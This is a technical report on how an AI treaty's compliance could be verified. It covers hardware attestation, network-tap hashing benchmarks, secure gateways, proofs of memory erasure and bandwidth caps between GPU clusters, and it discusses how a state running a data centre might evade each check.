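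A verifier would rather check one trustworthy report on a rack than 108 separate reports on its processors, but a rack-level report has to prove that the parts belong together. In a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed this among the challenges they had faced, along with inconsistent implementations and gaps in standards. They were concerned about relay and substitution attacks. For example, an owner could forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU in another room and return that GPU's validly signed report while a different GPU did the work.

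On earlier servers, Intel or AMD vouched for the CPU enclave and NVIDIA vouched for the GPU. NVIDIA makes both processors in the new Vera Rubin rack. This is simpler for a buyer that already trusts NVIDIA, but a government that does not would lose its only evidence from another manufacturer.

NVIDIA now also offers Confidential Bare-Metal, which lets an AI developer operate and verify dedicated machines itself, without giving the infrastructure provider access. This protects a developer that places its models in somebody else's data centre. Under a treaty, however, the developer may be the party that needs monitoring, and this product gives it more control over the machine.

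### What a customer learns and what a treaty verifier needs

A Tinfoil customer learns that one session reached a known program running a known model, which is all the customer needs. The conversation is just as private if the same machine did something else an hour earlier, or if the machine next to it is running a banned model.

A treaty verifier's main concern is what other work the same GPUs do. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. An owner could run attested inference for 16 hours a day, restart the GPUs with confidential mode off, train a forbidden model for the other 8 hours, and start the approved software again in the morning. Every customer would receive a valid report, but the reports would not cover a third of the machine's time. Switching would waste little time, since Yin and Wang cut the loading time for a 120-billion-parameter model on a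 confidential B300 from 287 seconds to about 8.

More frequent challenges would help, provided the verifier had a complete list of the chips and treated missed responses as suspicious. But NVIDIA's confidential mode does not guarantee availability, and the host can stop an enclave at any time, so a missed response could be due to cheating, maintenance or a crash. A record of all the cluster's network traffic could be a better check for completeness, because it would also cover work done outside the enclaves.

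The verifier also has to know where the machine is, which would require something like the timing checks in the previous section. It must also know whether the owner has opened the machine, which attestation is not designed to detect.

Privacy products may destroy evidence that a verifier needs. Tinfoil's customers pay for a service advertised as having provable zero data retention, and its enclaves keep nothing between requests. But recomputation requires somebody to store the inputs and outputs. An enclave could export signed hashes without revealing what anyone wrote, but a verifier could use them for recomputation only if the prover or its customers kept the matching data.

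Tinfoil's service has a feature that could help with a harder problem, the use of an approved model for a banned purpose. In September 2026 Tinfoil described safeguards for its chat service, including separate safeguard models that run only inside enclaves. A treaty could require a similar filter against covert influence campaigns, and attestation could show a verifier that the filter was loaded without revealing any prompts. The filter would catch only what it was trained to recognise, and a state would have plenty of time to find wording that gets past it. Even so, attesting the filter as well as the main model seems more promising than attesting the main model alone.

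### Tinfoil's audit with Pour Demain

Tinfoil has done some governance work. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a project in which Tinfoil provided enclaves for Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that works on AI policy. The project aimed to let an outside auditor examine a model's internals without being able to copy the model.

Auditors want this because outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Developers worry that their weights will leak, and auditors may not want to show developers their test questions.

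In what Tinfoil calls a verifiable clean room, the developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test, and both agree on the program that will combine them. The enclave runs that program and releases only the agreed results. Attestation lets the auditor confirm that the test used the right weights and the developer confirm that the program will not send them out. Pour Demain's design allows limited inspection of the model's internals, such as recording its activations (the intermediate values it computes) or altering them to see how its behaviour changes. It also monitors and restricts what leaves the enclave, since enough recorded activations could reveal a lot about a model.

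Pour Demain tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. Confidential mode slowed the work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary inference. The inspection tool has to copy out activations as each layer runs, so it turns off the recorded command sequences that normally limit the slowdown. This seems to explain most of the slowdown, because ordinary inference software with the same feature turned off slowed by 33% without any inspection code. For an audit that runs for a few days, a third more computing time is probably acceptable.

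The trial showed that the method works on a very large model, but McCann-Sayles and Verma name no developer that took part, so it did not show that a leading developer would submit a secret model on these terms. Nobody tried to extract weights through the permitted results. The clean room is a bench prototype on the five-stage scale, because Pour Demain measured its performance but nobody has operated it as part of a developer's normal service.

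The clean room could also help verify that the model in use is the one that passed agreed tests, which is one of the claims Amodo suggested verifying. The auditor would record the hash of the tested weights, and users could check that the enclave answering their requests had loaded weights with the same hash. Tinfoil already offers both parts. The remaining problem is again completeness, because a developer could serve the tested model to the public and keep another for itself.

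No comparable governance project by Phala, Cohere or Fortanix has been confirmed. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, shows that a leading developer is interested in the technology, but the paper is about protecting users' data and the developer's model.

### Whether to reuse the products

The practical argument for reuse is strong because confidential-computing companies already do the tedious work of connecting enclaves, checking certificates, updating software without breaking attestation and explaining failures to users. A governance startup that built its own version would spend years, and much of its grant money, running into ordinary bugs that these companies have already found. Aarne argues that commercial benefits, such as greater customer trust, are already driving the technology forward.

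Some of the code is also open to inspection. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) announced a collaboration with Tinfoil's open-source project on running proprietary models with private data. In October 2026 Tinfoil reported replacing about a million lines of general-purpose firmware with 300 lines of assembly code written for its own machines. It moved the remaining complexity into earlier build steps, and the enclave measures their results. Experts from two rival governments negotiating a treaty could plausibly read 300 lines together, though they would have to examine the build steps too.

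Tinfoil's outside reviews are weaker evidence than they may appear, and neither is equivalent to a pilot that testers have tried to break. The company is SOC 2 compliant, but that standard mostly covers how an organisation manages security, not whether its chips resist tampering by their owner. Tinfoil also lists a security audit with Trail of Bits, a respected security firm, but its fact sheet includes no findings.

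The main argument against reuse is that all these products depend on NVIDIA. A verifier that distrusted Tinfoil could switch to Phala or Fortanix, but it would still rely on NVIDIA's keys and closed GPU firmware. Tinfoil's own firmware is short, but it runs on the host side, and NVIDIA's remains closed. Secure boot can show that NVIDIA signed its firmware but cannot show that the firmware is free of flaws. Two friendly governments, or a regulator and a domestic company, might accept this dependence, but rival governments probably would not.

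NVIDIA could reduce the problem by publishing its firmware or letting both governments inspect it, and its commercial customers may eventually push it to do so. Those customers are much less likely to demand a completeness check. Someone who wants a private conversation gains nothing from proof that the rest of the data centre was idle, and the operator would have to reveal something about its other customers' work to provide it.

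## Bench tests of recording a cluster's network traffic

A foreign verifier that uses enclaves depends on NVIDIA's keys, and the enclaves' attestation reports give no evidence about work done outside them. Some teams have therefore attached their equipment to the network cables instead. A data centre's owner always has to send instructions in and get results out, and a network tap can record both without relying on the AI chips. Cankaya makes taps the default way to collect evidence in the MIRI design.

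The verifier keeps the hashes and can later ask the prover for the matching data and the job they came from. A prover that ran a secret job then has to explain traffic that belongs to no declared job. The prover can still hand over the real data and lie about what they were for, so the designs use recomputation as well as taps.

None of this works unless the tap can keep up with the cable, which is difficult at the speeds AI clusters use.

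### External and internal links

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya distinguishes a data centre's links to the outside world from the internal links between its chips and storage, which can carry far more data. A group of 256 H100s serving a large language model might produce 385,000 tokens a second. With each token sent in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, that is 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 Gbit/s, which a cheap network card could record. During training, the same group could exchange up to 204.8 Tbit/s with other groups, more than 250,000 times as much.

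If external taps captured everything, the verifier would in principle need no others, because the owner couldn't start a secret job or collect its results without being recorded. Internal taps are a backup. On storage links, they record which models and datasets the chips load. On links between chips, they record intermediate results, such as the gradients (proposed changes to the model) that chips share during training. These results are so distinctive that a single captured sample can identify a particular computation.

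An internal tap misses any traffic that stays below it in the network. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single pod, so a developer could train a frontier model inside one pod without sending anything past a tap installed between pods.

Optical fibre is easier to tap than copper cable. On fibre, a passive splitter can divert 5% or 10% of the light to a recorder while the rest continues to its destination. The splitter contains no electronics and cannot change the data. Copper cables, which connect the GPUs inside NVIDIA's largest racks, cannot be split this way. A device has to read the electrical signal and send it on, which adds delay and requires help from the company that makes the switches or signal boosters. Cankaya expects copper taps to be costly and at least a year away from manufacture.

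### Amodo's tests on live traffic

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of whether off-the-shelf equipment can hash all the traffic on a 400 Gbit/s link (about 50 gigabytes a second). Amodo chose that speed because it could buy suitable parts. AI data centres already use 800 Gbit/s links, and 1.6 Tbit/s links are arriving in 2026.

Networks send data in frames, and many small frames are harder to process than a few large ones. The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, or 84 bytes counting the gap and start marker that go with it. A full link can therefore carry

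400 × 10⁹ ÷ (84 × 8) ≈ 595 million frames per second.

With the 9,000-byte "jumbo" frames common in AI data centres, the figure is only about 5.5 million.

The server was a Dell PowerEdge R7615 with a 32-core AMD EPYC 9354P processor and 128 GB of memory. Its network card was an NVIDIA BlueField-3, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a card with its own processors and memory. Amodo compared versions of the BLAKE3, AES-GMAC and SipHash algorithms.

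Amodo first timed the algorithms on data already in the server's memory. SipHash and AES-GMAC exceeded 400 Gbit/s even on 64-byte inputs. BLAKE3, which works best on large inputs, needed about 4 kilobytes at a time to reach that speed.

Then Amodo sent real packets over a cable. One server could not both generate and hash them at full speed, so a second server generated the traffic. The first server passed each frame to the hashing program, bypassing the operating system. That server's processor can run 64 threads, two per core.

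| Frame size | Result on live traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 and 128 bytes | No algorithm kept up |
| 512 bytes | No algorithm kept up, but the gap was smaller |
| 1,500 bytes | SipHash kept up with 48 threads and AES-GMAC with 63; BLAKE3 fell short |
| 4,096 bytes | AES-GMAC kept up with 16 threads and SipHash with 32; BLAKE3 fell short |
| 9,000 bytes | All three kept up |

The processor had hashed 64-byte inputs from memory fast enough, so most of the problem with small frames came from the overhead of receiving each one. Using more threads than the processor has cores made the problem worse, because pairs of threads then had to share a core. Amodo thinks a server with 64 physical cores might keep up with 512-byte frames. The real shortfall at 64 bytes is larger than the measured one, because the second server could not fill the link with frames that small.

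An honest prover would probably send mostly large frames, which would rarely overload such a tap. But a dishonest prover could send bursts of tiny frames so that the tap drops some and records no hash of them. A passive tap can't slow the link down to catch up, so it has to handle the worst case or at least record that it missed frames.

Amodo also varied the source addresses of its test packets so that the card would spread them across the processor's cores. Otherwise, every packet would have gone to the same core. It is not yet clear whether traffic in a real AI cluster would spread as evenly.

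### Why servers and network cards are not enough

A network card would be a much more convenient tap than a whole server, so Amodo also tried hashing on the BlueField-3 itself. The card's 16 processor cores were too slow with every algorithm. Its encryption circuits, which can compute AES-GMAC, levelled off at about 162 Gbit/s whatever the packet size. The card's memory set this limit because each frame had to travel from memory to the circuits and back, so the memory carried about twice as much data as the link.

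NVIDIA advertises 400 Gbit/s for the same circuits when they process packets without storing them first. But in that mode the card reports to the software only whether a packet passed its check. To provide the hash itself, the card has to copy the whole packet into memory, which brings back the bottleneck.

The remaining option is to put a server on every link. Each server takes up two units of rack height, so an installation with 10,000 links would need nearly 500 racks of servers used only for hashing. The number of servers could double, because Amodo hashed traffic in only one direction and a busy link carries 400 Gbit/s each way.

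Amodo concludes that some verification plans will probably need custom chips or field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA can run many copies of a hashing circuit in parallel, in a device much smaller than a server. Amodo plans to build an FPGA prototype but has not yet published results for one.

From published FPGA results, Cankaya estimates that 12 copies of a circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, would process about 410 Gbit/s. Together with the circuits that read packet headers, they would fill less than a quarter of a $4,000 chip. Twelve copies would be enough for large frames, but keeping up with 64-byte frames would take about 20, because SHA-3 reads data in 136-byte blocks and hashing such small frames one at a time would waste more than half of each block. The 20 copies should still fit on the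 chip.

Financial markets already use similar equipment. The German stock exchange records its traffic with dozens of FPGA-based taps, and commercial models run at up to 400 Gbit/s. This is good evidence that the engineering is possible. However, the exchange runs the network it records, whereas a treaty verifier would have to leave its taps on a network run by the prover.

### How long a hash has to be

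A short hash is quicker to store, but two different packets are more likely to share it. For a hash with *N* possible values, the expected number of hashes before the first accidental repeat is

*E* = √(π*N* ÷ 2).

This is far smaller than *N*, because each new hash could match any of the earlier ones. A 64-bit hash has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so the first repeat is expected after about 5.4 billion hashes, or about 9 seconds at 595 million packets a second. With 128 bits, it is expected after about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ hashes, or about 1,200 years at the same rate. Amodo therefore ruled out hashes shorter than 128 bits.

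The 1,200-year figure is for one link. If 10,000 links fed a single log, each at the same rate, the first repeat would come after about 45 days. An accidental repeat does little harm, since neither side can choose where it falls, and timestamps would usually show which packet the verifier meant. A deliberate repeat is much more serious, because a prover that can compute the hash itself could search for two files with the same hash, one innocent and one not. For a 128-bit hash this also takes around 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts, which may be within reach of a state with a data centre full of chips. Standard hash functions such as SHA-256 produce 256 bits for this reason.

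Longer hashes also make the log bigger. At 595 million packets a second, 128-bit hashes for one link would take up about 820 terabytes a day. With 9,000-byte frames, the total would fall to under 8 terabytes. A commenter on Amodo's post suggested combining the hashes into chains or trees and storing only the final value of each. This would save a lot of space, but if the prover lost one packet from a chain, nobody could check the rest.

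### Keyed hashes and their secret

AES-GMAC and SipHash are keyed hashes, which combine data with a secret key to produce a tag. Only someone with the key can compute or check the tag. If the key is only in the verifier's tap, a valid tag shows that the tap produced it, and the prover cannot search for matching files because it cannot compute their tags.

The protection ends if the prover learns the key. An AES-GMAC tag is computed with fairly simple algebra, so anyone with the key can change a message and then work out a small correction that restores the original tag. Amodo demonstrates the same trick on CRC32, an error-checking code that has no key, with two payment messages, one for 1,000 and one for 9,000, whose padding makes their CRC32 values identical. SipHash's designers likewise meant it to resist people who do not know its key. With AES-GMAC or SipHash, a prover that had extracted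 the key could keep false data that matched the genuine log.

Amodo's best results depend on keeping the hash key secret. BLAKE3, the only one of the three hash functions designed to be secure without a key, kept up with the traffic only when the frames were 9,000 bytes. A tap that used a keyed hash would have the same weakness as an attested chip, because the prover could physically reach a device that holds a valuable key.

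A keyed hash also makes it harder for the prover to protect itself. The prover wants to recompute every tag to check that the tap is not smuggling out its data, but it can't without the key. The verifier could release old keys later, but the prover could then forge data to match old tags, unless it had already committed to its stored data with an ordinary hash. A slower hash without a key avoids this problem, which is another reason to use FPGAs.

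### What taps would cost

Cankaya has published estimates for each type of link, as a share of the cost of the whole data centre.

| Links | What the tap records | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| External | All traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Storage | Hashes of all traffic | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Between groups of chips, and deeper | Random samples | 0.2% to 1.5% |

The cost estimate for external traffic starts from xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 GPUs and cost about $9.3 billion. Serving language models at full capacity would produce about 600 Gbit/s of external traffic. Cankaya multiplies this by 100, in case real traffic is much heavier. Recording that much would require about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Even at ten times that total, the taps would cost about 0.1% as much as the data centre.

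The estimates for internal links depend on more assumptions. Recording everything that passes between groups of chips would take an impossible amount of storage, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every such link and using an optical switch to pick one at random. Sampling about 0.01% of the traffic would cost around $25,000 for a group of 256 GPUs worth $12 million, or 0.2%. The cost rises towards 1.5% for taps deeper in the network, where the owner may have to replace transceivers whose light is too weak to split. The storage estimate assumes that average use of the links is about 6%. These estimates are not settled, since an appendix to the same note puts storage taps at 0.6% to 0.75%.

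Diverting light may also make the network less reliable. Data from Meta's data centres show that some links already run close to the weakest signal they can use, and Cankaya expects that diverting even 10% of the light would cause measurably more failures. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of GPUs, so the lost work could cost more than the splitters.

All the estimates cover only materials, not the physical security needed to stop the prover from running a cable around the taps. They come from an advocate of the approach, and Amodo's engineers gave feedback on them, so Amodo's support for taps is not fully independent confirmation.

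Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. Cankaya cites forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2027. Monitoring all of them would take about 390,000 optical switches, but manufacturers may make only about 50,000 a year by 2029. A treaty would therefore probably begin with external taps and add internal ones over several years.

### Ulyssean's prototype

Ulyssean appears to have built a tap before Amodo did. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) credits Ulyssean with a prototype in 2025 and Amodo with one in 2026, both using physical taps. This is better evidence that Ulyssean works on verification than its backer's vague profile of the company.

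The prototype's speed, hashing method and any test results are unconfirmed, so it cannot be compared with Amodo's, and Ulyssean still cannot be placed on the five-stage scale. Amodo's hashing set-up has reached the bench stage as a component, since the company published its measurements and the equipment it used.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

A tap on an external link handles all the data that leaves the building, including users' conversations and perhaps model weights. *If you can't trust then verify*, an introduction for general readers to Cankaya's proposals, notes that this would make the data centre's operator very nervous. One solution is a tap that both sides trust, but Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades, without success, to build electronics that rival states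 could both trust.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a "secure gateway" that avoids the need for such electronics. It is located just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, and all external traffic passes through it. An outgoing packet goes through these steps:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together. Each commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
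2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries as little information as possible.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. An optical splitter on that last line gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover recomputes the hash from its own data to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

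The prover also controls when the hashes go out, so the verifier's processor can't send messages through their timing. The verifier has its own splitter to check that the prover hasn't altered the hashes. Each side can therefore use processors the other distrusts, and both rely on optical parts simple enough to inspect.

So far this design has run only as a software simulation, at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed Amodo tested. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 Gbit/s, but only for settings where everyone trusts the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, and call for specialists to attack it.

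### Packets that nobody can reproduce

Amodo considers the most important open question to be what the tap should hash. A network may send the same answer in three packets one day and four the next, with different headers each time, and data centres do not normally keep the headers. If the tap hashed them and the prover lost a single random number, the prover could not reproduce the hash, and an honest job would look like cheating.

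The tap could hash only the contents and ignore the headers, which Amodo found makes almost no difference to speed. But the two sides would still have to agree where one piece of content ends and the next begins. Cutting the traffic into small pieces makes each hash easier to reproduce but threatens the prover's secrets, because a verifier with the hash of a short message can hash likely messages until one matches. Larger pieces make guessing impractical, but one missing byte spoils the check for more data. Cankaya describes early simulations of reproducing traffic as promising, but they need further testing.

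### Encrypted traffic

Encrypted traffic can still be checked as long as the prover holds the keys. The tap hashes the encrypted data, and the prover saves each session's key and gives it to the checking environment after the session ends. According to Cankaya, most internal links in today's AI clusters are unencrypted, including those on Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips.

Enclaves are harder to deal with because they are designed to hide the keys from the operator. If a data centre offered a service like Tinfoil's, with encryption that ended inside the enclave, the prover could record the traffic but not decrypt it for the verifier. Wider use of confidential computing could therefore make taps less useful. An active tap could decrypt the traffic and re-encrypt it on the way through, but customers buy private AI services to prevent that kind of access.

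### Hidden signals and untapped cables

The gateway's designers do not expect it to stop every hidden message. The largest remaining gap is in the AI models' outputs. The same prompt can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so a verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and a prover could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 Mbit/s this way, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days.

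Cankaya's note on taps gives a far lower estimate of around 100 bits a second, which it calls an informed guess and which assumes that strict rules limit what can leave the building. A prover trying to extract 0.1% of the output of a 100,000-GPU cluster would need roughly 2 or 3 Mbit/s, so taps could stop it under the lower estimate but not the higher one. Measurements on real traffic would help to settle this, as would software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released such software and says it slows the model only slightly. The gateway also does not limit hidden instructions going into the data centre, since users' prompts can contain anything.

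The verifier must also be sure that no cable bypasses the taps. One untapped 400 Gbit/s fibre could carry a 1-terabyte model out of the building in 20 seconds without leaving any sign in the log. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the materials for physical defences against such bypasses would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster, assuming a guarded building with regular inspections. Lucid Computing says the hardest parts of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips are the number of devices and proving that they are installed correctly. Even with better hashing hardware, inspectors would have to trace the cables and make sure that nobody added another after they left.

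## Bench tests of memory wipes, bandwidth caps and recomputation

A traffic log shows what went into a cluster and what came out, but not what the chips did in between. A prover could openly load a permitted dataset, secretly train a model on it, and keep the result in memory until the monitoring ended. It could also declare one model and run another. A verifier therefore wants evidence that no undeclared work ran, which Amodo Design calls completeness, and that the declared work ran as stated, which it calls correctness. Memory wipes and bandwidth caps help mainly with completeness, and recomputation helps mainly with correctness. Engineers have so far tried all three only on small set-ups.

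### How a machine proves that it has erased its memory

A memory wipe destroys whatever the prover has stored in that memory. If the verifier has a cluster wiped every day, a hidden training run loses its progress each time unless the prover can copy it out past the taps. The verifier can't rely on asking for a deletion, because the prover controls the machine and can make it falsely report one.

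A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by making the machine fill its memory with data the verifier chose and then answer questions about them. If the data take up all the space, there is no room for anything else. The simplest version sends random data over the network. According to Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, sending the 500 TB needed for a whole rack over a 400 Gbit/s link would take two to three hours. Amodo instead used a method from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024), in which the machine generates the data itself:

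1. The verifier sends a seed, a short random number.
2. Starting from the seed, the machine computes a long series of 32-byte values called labels. Each label is a hash of its own position *n* and of several earlier labels, its parents: *L*(*n*) = *H*(*n* ‖ *L*(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ *L*(*p*ₖ)). The labels therefore form a graph of dependent hashes, and nobody can compute a late label without first computing those it depends on.
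3. The machine fills its memory with labels that are hard to recompute.
4. The verifier asks for the labels at randomly chosen locations, and the machine has to return each one within a time limit.
5. The verifier compares the answers with its own calculations from the same seed. It needs to work out only the parts of the graph it asks about, and can do so while the machine is still filling its memory.

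A prover that has kept a secret file in place of some labels has to recompute them when the verifier asks. The method is secure if

*q* < *γ*,

where *q* is the number of hashes a cheat can compute within the time limit and *γ* is the smallest number needed to recompute a missing label. Amodo measured 40.9 million hashes a second on a server processor and assumed a limit of 1 ms, so *q* = 40.9 × 10⁶ × 0.001 = 40,900. The graph's design requires *γ* to be a power of two, and Amodo chose 65,536, the smallest one above *q*.

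That margin is only a factor of 1.6, so a prover whose hardware hashed twice as fast could cheat, but widening it should be fairly easy. Amodo notes that reading a label from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and that fast network equipment adds only microseconds. With a limit of 0.1 ms, *q* would fall to 4,090 and the margin with the same graph would be a factor of 16.

Detection also depends on the number of challenges. If a prover kept 1 GiB of secret data in 130 GiB of memory and could not answer for the missing labels, 600 random challenges would catch it about 99% of the time. At 1 ms each, the challenges would take less than a second.

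### Help from other machines

The time limit also has to stop the prover from getting answers from a second computer. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), designers of such protocols assumed until 2019 that the prover had no outside help. Enforcing this isolation could mean jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal cage. Bursuc and colleagues require only that any helper be too far away to reply in time.

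In a data centre, a 1 ms limit does not achieve this, because a spare server in the next rack could hold the labels and reply in microseconds. The verifier would have to cut the links between machines during the wipe, or wipe every machine within reach at once. Amodo requires simultaneous wiping because the prover could otherwise move its data between disks or servers just ahead of the wipe.

The verifier also has to know how much memory the machine has. A machine with an undeclared extra drive can fill all its declared memory, answer every challenge and still keep hidden data on the extra drive. Inspectors would have to open the machines first and list what is inside.

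Amodo's choice of hash function also needs checking by a cryptographer before a verifier relies on it. Amodo used BLAKE3 on the GPU and a function called Dual-AES-PRF on the main processor, so that neither processor could easily help the other cheat. The security proofs for this type of protocol assume an ideal hash function, whose output nobody can predict without computing it. Amodo argues that Dual-AES-PRF is close enough, although it is not a cryptographic hash. But functions of this kind are normally guaranteed to be secure only while their key is secret, and here the prover needs the key to fill the memory. Giving the prover the key may turn out to be harmless.

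### How long a wipe takes

Someone cheating could discard labels that are easy to recompute, so only the hard ones, which Amodo calls robust, count towards the wipe. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion robust labels, but in a single graph the machine would have to calculate 9.1 trillion labels to get them and discard the rest. At 40.9 million labels a second, that would take more than 61 hours.

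The wipe times given here are Amodo's corrected figures. In its correction, the company says that the times it first published left out part of the requirement to use only robust labels, which would make a wipe look much faster than it is.

The solution was to split the memory into chunks and compute a smaller graph for each chunk in parallel. The computation per robust label scales roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so reducing a graph from 4.4 billion robust labels to 65,536 cuts the computation per label to about a quarter. Even smaller graphs would be faster, but *γ* shrinks with the graph and has to stay above *q*.

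Amodo first tried the basic method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. The method erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of working memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The hardest part was keeping the wiping program from overwriting the operating system, since the machine crashes if the program takes memory the system needs. Amodo removed everything it could from the operating system, including the display drivers, and built the wiping program into the core of what was left.

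The next tests used a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and a 32-core processor. Amodo timed wipes of the GPU and main memory, then scaled the results to estimate the wipe time for a compute tray (one of the servers that slide into a rack) of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system. The estimate was 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes.

Disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo's 1 TB drive initially reached its advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s, but after about 12 GiB the speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB/s. Drives like this write quickly only to a small part of their space, and a wipe has to fill all of it. Wiping the full terabyte took about 1 hour 35 minutes, and Amodo estimates that wiping the 15 TB in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

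| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB erased on a Raspberry Pi | Measured |
| 40.9 million hashes per second on a server processor | Measured |
| 1 ms time limit | Assumed |
| 43 minutes for a GB200 tray without disks | Extrapolated from timed wipes on the H200 server |
| 1 hour 35 minutes to fill a 1 TB drive | Measured |
| More than 24 hours for a GB200's disks | Extrapolated from that one drive |
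| Less than 1 GiB that cannot be wiped | Expected, with more work on the software |

A daily 43-minute wipe would take up about 3% of a data centre's computing time, which a prover might accept under a serious treaty. A 24-hour wipe could not be done daily, and even a weekly one would take up 14%. Writing to four drives in parallel should cut the 24 hours to about 6. Amodo is also considering data centres that keep their disks outside the compute trays, though the verifier would then have to monitor the links to the disks.

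Some memory has to survive the wipe, because the machine needs an operating system, drivers and keys to carry it out. One gibibyte is far smaller than a frontier model, but 1,000 trays that each kept that much could together hold a 1-terabyte model in pieces. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo lists wiping it among its open problems. So far the wipe is a bench prototype of one component, and nobody has published a wipe of a whole rack.

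### Capping the bandwidth between machines

A bandwidth cap limits how much traffic can pass between groups of chips, so that the groups can answer users' queries but cannot efficiently train a large model together. The cap applies all the time and does not require inspecting the data, whereas a memory wipe interrupts the work.

This works because training needs far more communication. When several copies of a model train together, they have to exchange their gradients at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take DeepSeek-R1 as an example, which has 671 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, its gradients come to 1.34 TB. A machine that sends and receives that much every 10 seconds needs

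2 × 1.34 TB ÷ 10 s ≈ 270 GB per second.

Copies of a model that only answer queries don't need to exchange data with one another. A group of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at 2 bytes per token, needs about 1.4 MB a second of bandwidth, almost 200,000 times less.

The inference figure assumes very compact messages. In an estimate for traffic taps, Cankaya allowed about 250 bytes per token, which would raise the figure to 180 MB a second. Training would still need about 1,500 times as much bandwidth, so a cap could sit well above inference traffic and well below training traffic, but where to set it depends on how an operator packages its replies.

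Amodo has built a bandwidth limiter for individual trays using DPUs, the network cards with their own processors that it also tried for hashing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a success, but the cap Amodo set, the workloads it ran and the results are unconfirmed. A separate card is a better place for a limiter than the server's own software. Counting bytes is much easier than hashing them, so the bottleneck Amodo found in its hashing tests should matter less for the limiter.

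In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published their own measurements from a project supervised by MIRI's technical governance team. They rented two Azure servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and connected them by a 100 Gbit/s link. A small program on each server counted the bytes that passed.

| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Training two language models, of 8 billion and 3.7 billion parameters | 2 to 3 GB/s |
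| Answering text queries | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

They propose a cap of 1 MB/s. One of their training runs moved more than 10 TB between the nodes. Transferring that much data takes less than an hour and a half at 2 GB/s and nearly four months at 1 MB/s. Any cap is less effective against training methods that need less communication, including some reinforcement learning, but the low-communication method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried was still clearly distinguishable from inference.

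The cap suits Sarbakysh and Moskvin's equipment better than it would suit a real service. The image test served one request every two seconds and already came within a third of the limit, so a faster server could easily exceed it while obeying the rules. The verifier also has to allow exceptions for loading models, because a 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter would take about 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest having a server the verifier trusts check each model before passing it on.

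The researchers acknowledge that a prover could trivially fake their readings, because the counting program runs on the prover's own machines. The program also sampled traffic only every 15 seconds, so a prover could send short bursts between samples until they triggered a second alarm, set at 2 GB an hour. A hard limit on traffic, enforced by a separate device, would fix the sampling problem and partly prevent the faking.

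### Lucid's design for larger clusters

Frontier models do not fit on two GPUs, so a practical bandwidth cap has to go around a larger group. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into pods just big enough to run the largest permitted model. Its example pod is a rack of 72 GPUs running a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters.

Lucid would limit each pod to 1 Gbit/s in each direction, or 125 MB/s, averaged over a minute. That is 125 times the cap from the A100 study, but the pod has 36 times as many GPUs as one of the study's nodes, so the limit per GPU is only about 3.5 times higher. Lucid set the pod's limit by working out the most bandwidth that honest users could need. Text queries would bring in at most 5 or 6 MB/s, including packaging overhead, while a service that processed mostly images might need 30 to 60 MB/s.

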